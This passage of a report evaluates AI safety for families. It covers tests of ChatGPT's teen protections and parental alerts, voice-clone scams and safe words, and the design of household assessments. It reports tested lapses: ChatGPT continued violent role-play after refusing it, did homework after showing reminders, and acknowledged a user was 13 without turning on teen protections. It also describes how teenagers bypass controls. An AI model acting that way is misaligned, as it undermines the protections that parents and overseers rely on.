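The number of controls is one obstacle. For *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a researcher at Parent Zone, a British family-advice organisation, created accounts for an adult and a 13-year-old and opened every safety option available to either. The researcher found 747 tools on eight popular platforms, compared with 121 in 2023. Adding ChatGPT, two other apps, and the account centres of Google and Meta brought the total to 966.

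Part of the increase comes from a change in method, because in 2026 Parent Zone counted each option inside a bundle as a separate tool. Most of the rest were tools for all users, such as blocking and muting, and not tools for supervising a child. Still, a parent who opens the settings has to work out which of these matter. Finding and activating all 966 took three and a half hours, or about 13 seconds each:

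3.5 × 3,600 ÷ 966 ≈ 13

That was half the time the smaller set took in 2023, so the tools have become much easier to use. But the researcher didn't have to decide whether each setting suited a particular child, or explain it to one. The total also leaves out registering for supervision on X, which requires the parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate and can take up to 60 days.

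Parent Zone also surveyed 50 parents, of whom 68% said they could find the tools they wanted most or all of the time. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, and parents could only judge the tools they knew about. One parent asked for a checklist of recommended settings, which is close to what a good household AI risk assessment would provide.

Other parents don't know that the tools exist or lack the time to use them. Three quarters of parents in Common Sense Media's EU survey said they knew little or nothing about AI safety features. In France, 42% of parents felt they had no support in helping their children manage AI. Jessica Galissaire, a researcher at Interface, said in The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) that parents with limited digital knowledge or little time could find controls particularly difficult. Restrictions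 can also cause conflict. Parent Zone cites a poll by the research agency More in Common in which about a third of parents said that setting limits on being online led to arguments.

Most of these reasons belong to coping appraisal, so another alarming story about chatbots won't remove them.

### More than 4,000 prompts

Parents who do link accounts have to trust that the controls work. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, is the most detailed outside test of whether they do. Testers ran prompts on teenage accounts between 13 July and 17 August, before the new teen protections launched, and ran the same prompts again with the protections on between 25 August and 28 September. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each period.

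Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to respond correctly to at least 95% of such prompts. The table gives ChatGPT's results on an account registered to a 13-year-old.

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
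|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer a resource for about one in four prompts that needed one. It named a hotline in 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm, down from 88%. However, it generally refused to give harmful instructions, and the psychiatrists judged much of its advice clinically sound.

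Common Sense Media argues that some protections got worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they fell short. With 201 prompts, a drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is large enough to take seriously, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the new teen settings are not necessarily the cause. Real teenagers don't send messages in the same proportions as the testers did, so 74% is not the share of troubled teenagers who would get help.

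Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. ChatGPT fell below the organization's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms it tests for, which was enough to decide the rating.

#### The alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent account. In every conversation, the teenager talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

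The main tests ran for weeks on older accounts and produced four parent alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 541 crisis-level prompts on one account, and its parent got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, testers sent 251 on another account, and its parent also got two alerts, each within an hour of testing on its topic. The alerts didn't give the time of the conversation. Neither post-launch alert was repeated, although the testers kept sending messages on the same subjects.

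Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time might not trigger an alert.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the assessment's findings. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the company's argument that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI says a parent's alerts start working about three hours after the accounts are linked, a detail it added to a help article after reading a draft of the assessment.

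Common Sense Media rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't give the number in each group, which would do much to settle the argument. If several accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, OpenAI's explanation fails for those accounts. If nearly all were newer, the experiment mostly shows that alerts don't work in the first three hours, which is a minor flaw for a family that links accounts once and keeps them linked. The four alerts don't show which explanation is right, because they came from accounts that were both older and full of earlier crisis messages.

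The two alerts before the launch are harder for OpenAI to explain, because a three-day delay is much longer than the linking period. In November 2025, Common Sense Media also found delays of at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The alerts after the launch came faster, so OpenAI may have improved the system in between.

OpenAI and the testers also disagree about what the product is supposed to do. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that OpenAI designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts, so it doesn't regard leaving them early as a loophole. OpenAI also says its own larger-scale data show hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 during the test period. Both this and the testers' result could be true if more teenagers raised these subjects, or if the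 increase came from subjects such as drug use, where the testers also saw an increase (from 4% to 58%). OpenAI has not published the data in a form that outsiders can check.

Both organisations have something at stake. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, though a harsh verdict suggests that the money didn't make it lenient. As an advocacy group, it also gets more attention for alarming results than reassuring ones. But it published its test dates, prompt counts and limitations, so readers can judge the work.

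### When no news looks like good news

Most parents who link accounts will never get an alert, because most teenagers never discuss a crisis with a chatbot. But a lack of alerts can also mean that the link isn't active yet, that the teenager uses a second account, or that the system missed something. Parents can't tell these cases apart on their phones, and will naturally take the lack of alerts as good news.

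How much comfort the silence should give depends on how many crises the system catches. Suppose 2% of teenagers disclose a crisis to a chatbot in a given year, and the system never sends a false alarm. The chance that a teenager has disclosed one, when the parent has heard nothing, is:

- if alerts catch 90% of crises: 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%
- if alerts catch 20% of crises: 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.98) ≈ 1.6%

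(The 2%, 90% and 20% are invented for the example.) A good alert system cuts the parent's uncertainty to a tenth, while a bad one barely reduces it. Parents can't tell which kind they have, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its alerts miss a crisis, and a dozen or so test accounts are too few to estimate it.

A silent failure is worse than an obvious one because parents don't know to fix it. When a stair gate breaks, it swings open and the parent notices. A smoke alarm can fail unnoticed, but it has a test button. There is no obvious way to test ChatGPT's alerts other than typing a crisis message into the child's account. Common Sense Media recommends that each alert include the time of the conversation and that a page show whether protections are active. Both changes would help parents a little.

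The chatbot's replies can mislead parents too. Testers registered some accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as middle-school pupils. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but the teen protections never turned on. A parent reading the chat might reasonably have assumed that they were on.

Nobody knows whether any of this makes parents less careful. Common Sense Media predicts that the product "could give parents false confidence", but its testers studied the chatbot, not parents. FOSI found that 81% to 86% of parents and children in families with controls thought the controls worked. However, parents can judge from experience only whether a control works while they are looking. Controls might make parents feel safe, as the training page did for some employees in the Zurich phishing study. To find out whether they also become less careful, researchers would have to compare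 how often parents with and without linked accounts talk to their children about chatbots, ideally after randomly assigning which parents link accounts.

### Protections that are on by default

Parents have to find, understand and switch on parental controls, and some families drop out at each step. Protections that a company turns on for all teenagers don't depend on parents doing this. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes the two as separate layers in ChatGPT, with the default layer covering things like violent content and sexual role-play. Instagram also added default protections in 2024 with its Teen Accounts, which have built-in restrictions for users under 16.

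A weak default can protect more children than a strong control that few parents use. For example, if a parental control halves the risk of some harm and 10% of families turn it on, the average risk across all families falls by 5%. A default that reduces the risk by only a fifth but covers 90% of teenagers cuts the average by 18%.

Teenagers mostly keep the default settings. Meta reported in 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the built-in restrictions on their Teen Accounts. That is far higher than the share under parental supervision three years earlier, but partly because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. The figure also leaves out teenagers who gave a false age, and it doesn't show that the restrictions work.

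Common Sense Media's test shows how differently the protections in one product can perform:

| Protection in ChatGPT | Who turns it on | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing explicit sexual role-play | On by default | ChatGPT refused every time |
| Refusing violent role-play | On by default | It sometimes refused and then continued the scene anyway |
| Homework reminders | On by default | They appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then did the homework in all 80 |
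| Break reminders | On by default | Two appeared in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Study Hours | Parent or teenager | A teenager could leave by deleting a short tag from the message |
| Quiet Hours | Parent or teenager | They locked the app, unless the teenager changed the device's time zone |
| Crisis alerts | Parent, by linking accounts | None on new accounts and four on older ones |

The default that held up best was a flat refusal, which gives the teenager nothing to click past. The homework reminder was also automatic, but it only offered a choice, and a pupil with an essay due in the morning will probably choose the answer. Even in tutoring mode, a "Show me the answer" button appeared in 43% of replies on one account and 90% on another. A protective setting therefore needs to be both on by default and hard to bypass when the teenager wants to.

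The easiest way around all of these controls is to claim to be an adult. OpenAI tries to catch this by predicting users' ages from what they talk about and when they are online. Over seven days, the testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, school lockers and getting lifts from parents. Some prompts said the user was 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, which shows that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week in the adult product. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime, so the test was too short to show that the system never works.

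Companies also choose defaults that benefit them. On the testers' new teenage accounts, settings for personalised advertising and marketing were already on, although the testers saw no advertisements on 13-year-olds' accounts. OpenAI also uses teenagers' chats to train its models unless someone opts out. Families only have to turn these settings off once, so this task suits a checklist better than "monitor your child's AI use".

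In the French survey, 51% of parents thought schools should help children understand and manage AI, and 41% thought AI companies should. Galissaire wants the law to require companies to build in safety, because she thinks age limits and parental controls are not enough. Parent Zone reaches a similar conclusion about social media. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots.

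Until then, the limits that parents can set on ChatGPT depend heavily on the teenager's cooperation. A 15-year-old can unlink the accounts, delete the tag that starts tutoring mode or open a second account with a different birthday. Stephen Balkam, the head of FOSI, advises in Fortune (2025) that parents of older children act as "co-pilots", for instance by asking a child to show them how to set an app's privacy settings before allowing the app. He argues that children who help to set the rules are more likely to accept them. This is plausible, but the trial of the family media plan does not support it.

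## Voice-clone quizzes and the family safe word

No parental control or other household setting can stop a stranger from phoning a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice. The usual advice is for relatives to agree on a safe word. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, the American non-profit behind the Stay Safe Online website, promotes safe words through a campaign that combines a short quiz, a warning and a recommended action, all about this one AI risk.

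### The scam

A scammer copies a relative's voice from a recording, often a video the relative posted online, and phones the family claiming an emergency such as an arrest, accident or kidnapping. The cloned voice pleads for a few seconds, and then the scammer demands money at once, before anyone can check.

Cloning a voice is easy. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security company McAfee needed only three seconds of speech to make a clone that matched the speaker by 85%. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six cloning products in 2025, and four required users only to tick a box confirming they had the right to copy the voice.

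In one case Arshad describes, a man phoned a mother in Martinez, California, and told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising before the man cut the voice off. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She discovered the scam when she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

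Such calls are rare for any one family. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults and found that 6% had lost money to a scam in 2025, with similar rates at all ages. About 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 0.7% of adults lose money to an AI scam each year, and only some of those scams use a relative's cloned voice. The true figure may be higher, because victims don't always realise that the voice was artificial. Even so, a family could easily go ten years without needing its safe word.

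### The "Human vs AI" challenge

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Human vs AI* page plays visitors three recorded conversations with scammers and asks whether each scammer is a human or an AI. After each guess, visitors who mistook an AI for a human read "AI just fooled you!" and learn that this is why they need a safe word. Visitors who heard a human get the same advice whether or not they guessed correctly. Those who correctly identified an AI are congratulated and asked, "could you spot it in a real-life call?"

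Visitors test themselves by guessing, and the threat message gives the verdicts on their guesses, followed by the claim that scammers need no more than 15 seconds of audio. Visitors can then play *We Need to Talk*, a game by the non-profit CivAI in which they speak aloud to AI characters that answer in real time. CivAI (2025) launched the game in August 2025 after six months of work, and says the characters laugh, cry and yell. The Alliance warns visitors that the AI's distress can be unsettling. Another CivAI tool uses a visitor's own photo to show them in a simulated emergency. Of the AI warnings described so far, this tool is the most similar to showing patients a scan of their own arteries.

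The page's coping message is better than those in most AI warnings. Visitors learn to choose an unusual word, share it privately, practise using it and have different words for different groups. If they have no word, they can call back on a number they trust or ask a question only the real person could answer. In terms of protection motivation theory, the page gives people steps they can manage and a reason to think the action works, since a scammer can clone a voice without knowing the word. The remedy also doesn't depend on recognising the fake, so visitors who fail the quiz can still use it.

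However, people take the quiz alone, and they need at least one other person to set up a safe word. The low-effort package that got people in Columbus to order radon tests included an order form. The Alliance's page gives visitors instructions, but they still have to discuss kidnapping scams and safe words with their relatives later.

There appears to be no evaluation of whether visitors go on to agree a safe word. The National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025) announced in June that the campaign had won an award from the security-industry publication CSO for its creativity in teaching the public about voice scams, but the award is not evidence that families agreed safe words.

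### Can people hear the difference?

The challenge assumes that visitors will find AI voices hard to detect, and research mostly supports this. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool and ran two experiments for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two real people who had similar voices (a median of 11%), so they were not answering "same" to everything. A mother on the phone makes the same judgement, because she asks herself whether the caller is her daughter, not whether it is a machine.

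In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that half of all calls in which a relative begs for money are fake. A listener with this level of skill who decides that the voice is real will be wrong more than a third of the time:

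0.392 ÷ (0.392 + 0.674) ≈ 0.37

(The 0.392 is the share of clones that people took for real, and the 0.674 is the share of real voices that they recognised as real.)

Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, but their follow-up experiment had only 30 listeners and could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. Staying on the line also gives a scammer more time to manipulate the victim.

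Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used material closer to the content of a scam in *Can You Tell It's AI?* They played 22 Americans 16 opening lines from fake calls about bank accounts, taxes and prizes, half spoken by people and half by AI. Participants identified 37.5% of the clips correctly. This doesn't show that they did worse than chance, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. People who were unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also average 37.5%.

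A fairer measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well people can separate two kinds of signal, whichever answer they tend to favour. Like the effect size d, it is a distance between two averages in standard deviations, in this case between how artificial the AI voices and the real voices seem to listeners. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two apart at all. It comes from converting two percentages into positions on a bell curve (z) and subtracting one from the other:

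d′ = z(share of AI voices called AI) − z(share of real voices called AI)

Bhatti and colleagues found a d′ of about 0, which is no better than chance. The average percentages from Barrington and colleagues give a d′ of z(0.608) − z(0.326) ≈ 0.27 + 0.45 ≈ 0.7, which indicates some ability to discriminate, but not much.

The larger study is the better guide, because it used hundreds of voices. Bhatti and colleagues used two AI voices and two amateur speakers, and people reading a scam script aloud can sound artificial. Most listeners took five of the eight human clips for AI. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human voices, though not more real. The tools have also improved since the researchers made these clips.

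The participants in these studies all listened to strangers' voices, and none was frightened. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than a participant knows a voice from a five-second clip, which might help her notice a fake. But Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

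### What a correct guess teaches

Visitors can do well on the challenge without listening, so a correct guess is very weak evidence that they can hear the difference between human and AI voices. The page reveals beforehand that only one of the three recordings has human voices on both sides. Suppose a visitor guesses "AI" for the first one. If the verdict is "wrong", the other two must be AI. If it is "right", the verdict on the second guess gives away the third answer. This visitor always gets at least two out of three and has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

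A visitor who scores well by luck may wrongly conclude that they would recognise a fake. In January 2026, AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,696 American adults and found that 64% were already confident they could spot AI scams. It warned that this might give them a false sense of security. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, confidence was no guide to accuracy. Nearly half the participants were "very confident" about at least five of their answers. The 41% who had taken part in security awareness programmes still got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong.

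*Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* found that fraud victims were more likely than others to be confident that fraud would not happen to them. The researchers questioned people only once, so the study can't show whether confidence led to the fraud. It does suggest that some people are still confident after being defrauded.

Training people to detect AI voices by ear is not a promising alternative. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at detecting them. The researchers hope that more specialised training could help people use this sensitivity to tell AI voices from real ones.

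The most useful lesson of the challenge is therefore that people can't rely on their ears, and they learn it by getting answers wrong. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, 55% of participants said they became less confident as they heard more clips, and 23% became more confident. If visitors to the Alliance's page react the same way, more of them will lose false reassurance than gain it. The page also gives lucky guessers some protection by recommending a safe word to everyone, whatever they guessed. The bowel cancer programme similarly recommended screening to low-risk patients.

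### How quickly lessons about fraud fade

Even visitors who take the right lesson from the quiz may forget it. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial on investment fraud, *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021), with 1,976 members of a panel that represents American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about five tricks that fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns or inventing a deadline. Another read the same information, and a control group got nothing. Everyone then saw two fraudulent investment offers and a genuine one, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each.

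Three months later, the researchers sent the other version of the lesson as a reminder to half of the people who had received one. Three months after that, everyone rated the offers again, along with some new ones.

| Group | Willingness to invest in the frauds, straight after the lesson | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
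| Lesson and a reminder after three months | – | 5.2 |

The lesson cut people's willingness to invest in the frauds by about 40% at first, but six months later the effect had gone. Among people who got the reminder, a 9.5% reduction remained, about a quarter of the original effect. They were also 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions on a knowledge test correctly (43% of the control group did).

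The reminder may have worked because it was a second lesson or because it was more recent. People who got it had last seen the material three months before the final survey, while the others had last seen it six months before. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that got its only lesson at three months.

The benefit went mostly to participants who scored higher on cognitive tests. The reminder had almost no effect on the lowest-scoring third. In that third, people who had only read the text were slightly less likely than the control group to expect to lose money on the frauds, so the text may have harmed them. That result could be chance because it comes from one of several subgroups, but the video showed no such pattern, which is a reason to prefer spoken advice. The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody risked any money.

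Later research on other kinds of deception also supports reminders. The five studies in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* found that protection against misleading claims fades as people forget what they learned, and that a booster can make it last longer. This evidence is about attitudes to misinformation, not money.

Results last longer in some field settings. The phone-based practice sessions in Uganda were still reducing fraud losses six to nine months later, perhaps because people rehearsed what to do instead of only hearing about it. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) used a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria to test anti-fraud lessons alongside a technical way to prove that a message came from a payment company. The lessons improved people's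 knowledge and their trust in digital payments. A way for the sender to prove its identity is the business version of a safe word, and it spares people from having to remember the warning signs of a fake.

### Who has a safe word

Independent figures on how many families have a safe word are hard to find. The main estimate comes from Malwarebytes (2026), a company that sells security software and benefits when people worry about scams. In its survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain and the German-speaking countries, 81% were worried that someone would steal their family's likeness, but only 18% had created a family code word. Channel Insider's *AI is Reshaping Trust, Scams, and Identity Theft* gives 13% for the code word question, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

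If either figure is roughly right, at most about one in five worried people has a safe word (18 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.22). The others are worried too, so something else must explain why they don't have one. Even the 18% may be too high, because it counts people who say they created a word, and their relatives may not remember it.

Some older people seem to be familiar with safe words. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes six focus groups held in early 2025 with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many had already agreed code words with their families, and many checked suspicious news by contacting a relative directly. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

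The participants also saw weaknesses in these precautions. A relative may not answer the phone. Some participants ignored all unknown callers on their grandchildren's advice, and so missed urgent medical messages. A code word only helps people who suspect that something is wrong, and a good clone gives them less reason to. Focus groups can't show how common any of this is, and people who volunteer to talk about scams may be more careful than other people. But the groups do show that a grandchild can prompt a family to act. LaRubbio and colleagues suggest that schools teach pupils to agree a code word with their grandparents.

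Agreeing on a safe word can be awkward. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, one editor's partner objected to every suggestion by imagining how kidnappers might say it by accident. Another editor proposed a question that only the family could answer, but a relative typed the answer into a group chat and they had to start again. It was easiest for the editors who reused a word that had protected them from strangers at the school gate as children.

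A safe word also needs upkeep. *Safe Phrases*, guidance from the British bank Starling, advises families to change the phrase now and again. Frightening messages work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, so a scare may get a family to choose a word but will probably not get them to practise it. Hany Farid, one of the cloned-voice researchers, shares a safe word with his wife and advises couples to ask each other for it occasionally because it is easy to forget.

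### Remembering to ask

Farid also told Scientific American that the safe word works only if people think clearly enough to ask for it, and scammers do their best to prevent that. The man who phoned the mother in California told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her out of the house.

*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* suggests why a warning can fail at this moment. Its experiment warned some participants about a scam before showing them a made-up advertisement. The warning made the advertisement seem more manipulative only to those who thought carefully about it. The researchers believe that con artists' emotional appeals stop people from remembering what they know.

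Some people don't act on their suspicions. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* describes a British survey of more than 3,000 people in which 8% said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange.

A chain of invented figures shows how these losses add up. Suppose that 100 people finish a voice-clone quiz:

- 60% raise the idea with their family, which leaves 60 people
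- 50% of those families agree a word, which leaves 30
- 50% of those remember the word and ask for it under stress, which leaves 15

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15

The quiz would then protect 15% of the people who finished it, although a survey straight afterwards might find that most of them intended to choose a word. Doubling the share of families that agree on a word, from 50% to 100%, would raise this to 30%, and so would doubling the share that remember it and ask. A yearly rehearsal could therefore help as much as a much more persuasive quiz. If the Malwarebytes figure of 18% is right and half of those families would remember to ask, a safe word currently protects about 9% of families.

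### Calling back

People can hang up and ring the relative on a number already stored in their phone without agreeing on anything beforehand. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends doing this even if the caller begs them to stay on the line, and warns against trusting the number on the screen because scammers can fake it. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, also advises people to place the call themselves.

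Calling back skips the first two links of the invented chain, but it adds a new one, because the relative has to answer. If relatives pick up 60% of the time, calling back will protect as many people as the safe word as soon as 25% of listeners think of doing it:

0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

If half of them think of it, as in the safe-word calculation, calling back protects 30%. These figures are invented, like the others. The comparison only shows that a precaution one person can take alone starts with a large advantage over one the whole family must prepare.

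Calling back also works when the caller won't let the "relative" speak. In the California case the crying voice lasted only moments, so the mother would have had to demand a safe word from a man who was shouting orders at her. Ringing her daughter ended the scam, but by then the mother had sent the money.

The main weakness of hanging up and calling the relative is that the call may go unanswered. A parent who has just heard about a kidnapping may take the silence as proof. The parent then needs another number to try, such as the daughter's workplace or a friend likely to be with her. One participant in the focus groups planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew, and then ring that person. A safe word helps most when nobody can reach the relative, so families have good reason to use both methods. But using both will protect fewer people than the sum of the two percentages suggests,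 because someone too frightened to ask for the word will often be too frightened to hang up.

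## Designing and testing an AI assessment for families

After finishing a quiz, a family still has to act on it, and in the earlier cases most people dropped out at this point. Many homeowners who had decided to test for radon never ordered a kit, and many adults who meant to change a leaked password never did. A better assessment would focus less on measuring the family and more on helping them complete a few small tasks before leaving the screen.

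### Six rules and the evidence for them

| Rule | Case that supports it | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only questions that lead to an action | Workplace health questionnaires, which had convincing results only alongside health education | Moderate. No trial compared a short quiz with a long one |
| Have the family act before the page closes | The Columbus radon experiment, where instructions and an order form quadrupled orders among people who had already decided to test | Strong for small jobs, weak for large ones |
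| Put the remedy beside the threat | Fear appeals, which changed behaviour only when people also believed in the remedy | Fairly strong, but from six experiments |
| Give no overall "safe" score | The Zurich phishing study, where trained staff clicked more and some said the training page made them feel safe | Weak. Trials of disease-risk scores found little sign that good news makes people careless |
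| Check the child's account as well as the parent's | Surveys in which many children used AI without their parents knowing | Strong evidence that parents' answers are often wrong, but none that checking protects the child |
| Send reminders | The investment-fraud lesson, whose effect had gone after six months unless people got a second lesson | Moderate. One trial, with no real money at stake |

A designer can test a question by writing down what a family should do if it gives the worst answer. "How confident are you that you could recognise a cloned voice?" fails this test because no action follows from the worst answer, and a confident answer may well be wrong. If the answer to "Does Grandma have your number saved?" is no, someone can save it for her. Applying this test strictly would remove many of the questions in existing quizzes.

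Getting people to act on the spot has the best evidence behind it, but only when the task is small. Kentucky homeowners used their free radon kits, but few had the radon removed, even with a $600 discount. Zou and colleagues cite a similar finding from workplaces, where time and inconvenience discouraged employees from fully following security policies.

The rule against an overall score has the least evidence behind it. It may also make people less likely to start the assessment, because a score is probably one reason people start a quiz. A worrying personal verdict can also change behaviour. Hydari and colleagues summarise a field experiment by Jensen, Durcikova and Wright (2021), who varied whether security training described 138 people at a university as highly susceptible to attack. Over 11 weeks, this description made people better at avoiding phishing emails, but it did not change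 their stated intentions or how they protected their passwords.

A bad risk score might push some families to act, but a good score may well be wrong and could falsely reassure a family. A list of protective measures a family has not yet taken could give exposed families much the same push without implying that anyone is safe.

In the few studies that repeated a frightening message, its effect weakened. This suggests that reminders work best when they name an unfinished task, such as "You haven't rung Grandma yet", because they don't need a new scare story.

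### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties a particular moment to a particular action. "If a relative calls for money, I hang up and ring their number" is such a plan, whereas "I'll be careful about scam calls" is only an intention. The plan settles in advance what the listener will do, so she has less to work out while somebody is crying on the phone. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) describes laboratory experiments that explain why these plans work. People with a plan notice the moment more readily and then act with little conscious thought.

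Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report that planning had a pooled effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals, across 94 studies with more than 8,000 people. Breitwieser and Reinelt cite a newer estimate of 0.54 that combines earlier meta-analyses. An effect of 0.54 means the average person with a plan came closer to their goal than about 70% of people without one.

*From Intent to Action* (Story, Smullen and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant experiment in security. It tested ways to encourage Americans to pay with their phones, which protects them from criminals who tamper with card readers in shops. The 411 participants owned iPhones but had not used Apple Pay in a shop during the previous week. The control group read a short description of Apple Pay. A second group learned about card fraud, how Apple Pay protects against it and how to set it up. The third group got the same material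 as the second, then filled in a plan naming up to three places where they would pay by phone in the coming week.

A week later, 8.7% of the control group said they had used Apple Pay, compared with 18.3% of those who got the information and 27.2% of those who also made a plan. The plan appears to have added about 9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.085). If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the plan's effect runs from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of about 19. No group made a plan without the information, because earlier research suggested that plans help only people who already want to act.

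People pay in shops every week, but a family may go ten years before it gets a call in a cloned voice, and a plan that works for a week may not last that long. In the interviews that Story and colleagues held before their experiment, four of the people who returned for a second interview already had some trouble remembering their plan.

Other research also suggests that the real benefit is modest:

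- Effects on health behaviour were between d = 0.14 and 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively, and between 0.19 and 0.77 when people reported it themselves, according to a review summarised in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*.
- Plans reduced weekly drinking by only d = 0.14 in a meta-analysis of 16 studies by Cooke, McEwan and Norman (2022), in *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*.
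- Two randomised trials that combined planning with mental simulation failed to get people to exercise more (*Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity*). In an older experiment that Story and colleagues cite, 91% of people with a plan exercised in the following week, against 35% of people who got only motivational material.

For children aged 12 or under, Breitwieser and Reinelt pooled 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). Without the outlying studies, it fell to 0.18. One correction for missing or biased small studies reduced it to 0.15, while another raised it to 0.38. Only two of the 52 results had a low risk of bias. Effects were about 0.05 smaller for each extra year of age, so they would be expected to be smallest for 12-year-olds.

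In four of these studies, children filled in a prepared sheet instead of writing their own "if... then" sentence, and this seemed to work better. Four studies are too few to rely on, but a partly written plan is also easier for a tired parent to complete.

By the conversion rule in the section on fear appeals, an effect of d = 0.15 would raise the share of families taking a precaution from 20% to about 25%. That is a reasonable guess at what a plan can add, and including one takes a single sentence.

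### Five questions for one family

Nobody has tested the following example assessment. It is for a family of two parents, a 12-year-old and a grandmother who lives alone. One parent and the child do it together with their phones in hand, and the grandmother joins by phone. It opens with one sentence about the danger: "A scammer can copy a voice from a short video, so Grandma cannot rely on recognising yours."

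1. Everyone: "Does Grandma have two relatives' numbers saved in her phone?" If not, she saves them or writes them on a card while the others wait. She then says the plan aloud: "If a relative calls for money, I hang up and ring their number."
2. Everyone: "Do we all know the family's safe word?" If not, the family chooses one before ending the call. It should be a word that nobody has posted online, and nobody should type it into a group chat.
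3. The child: "Which apps have you used to talk to an AI this month?" The child opens each one and reads out the date of birth on the account. If a service doesn't accept 12-year-olds, the family closes the account and agrees where the child can use AI with an adult nearby.
4. The child: "Who would you show if a chatbot upset you or asked you to keep a secret?" The child finishes the sentence "If a chatbot upsets me or asks me to keep a secret, I show..." and messages that adult to tell them. The parent promises not to take the phone away for it.
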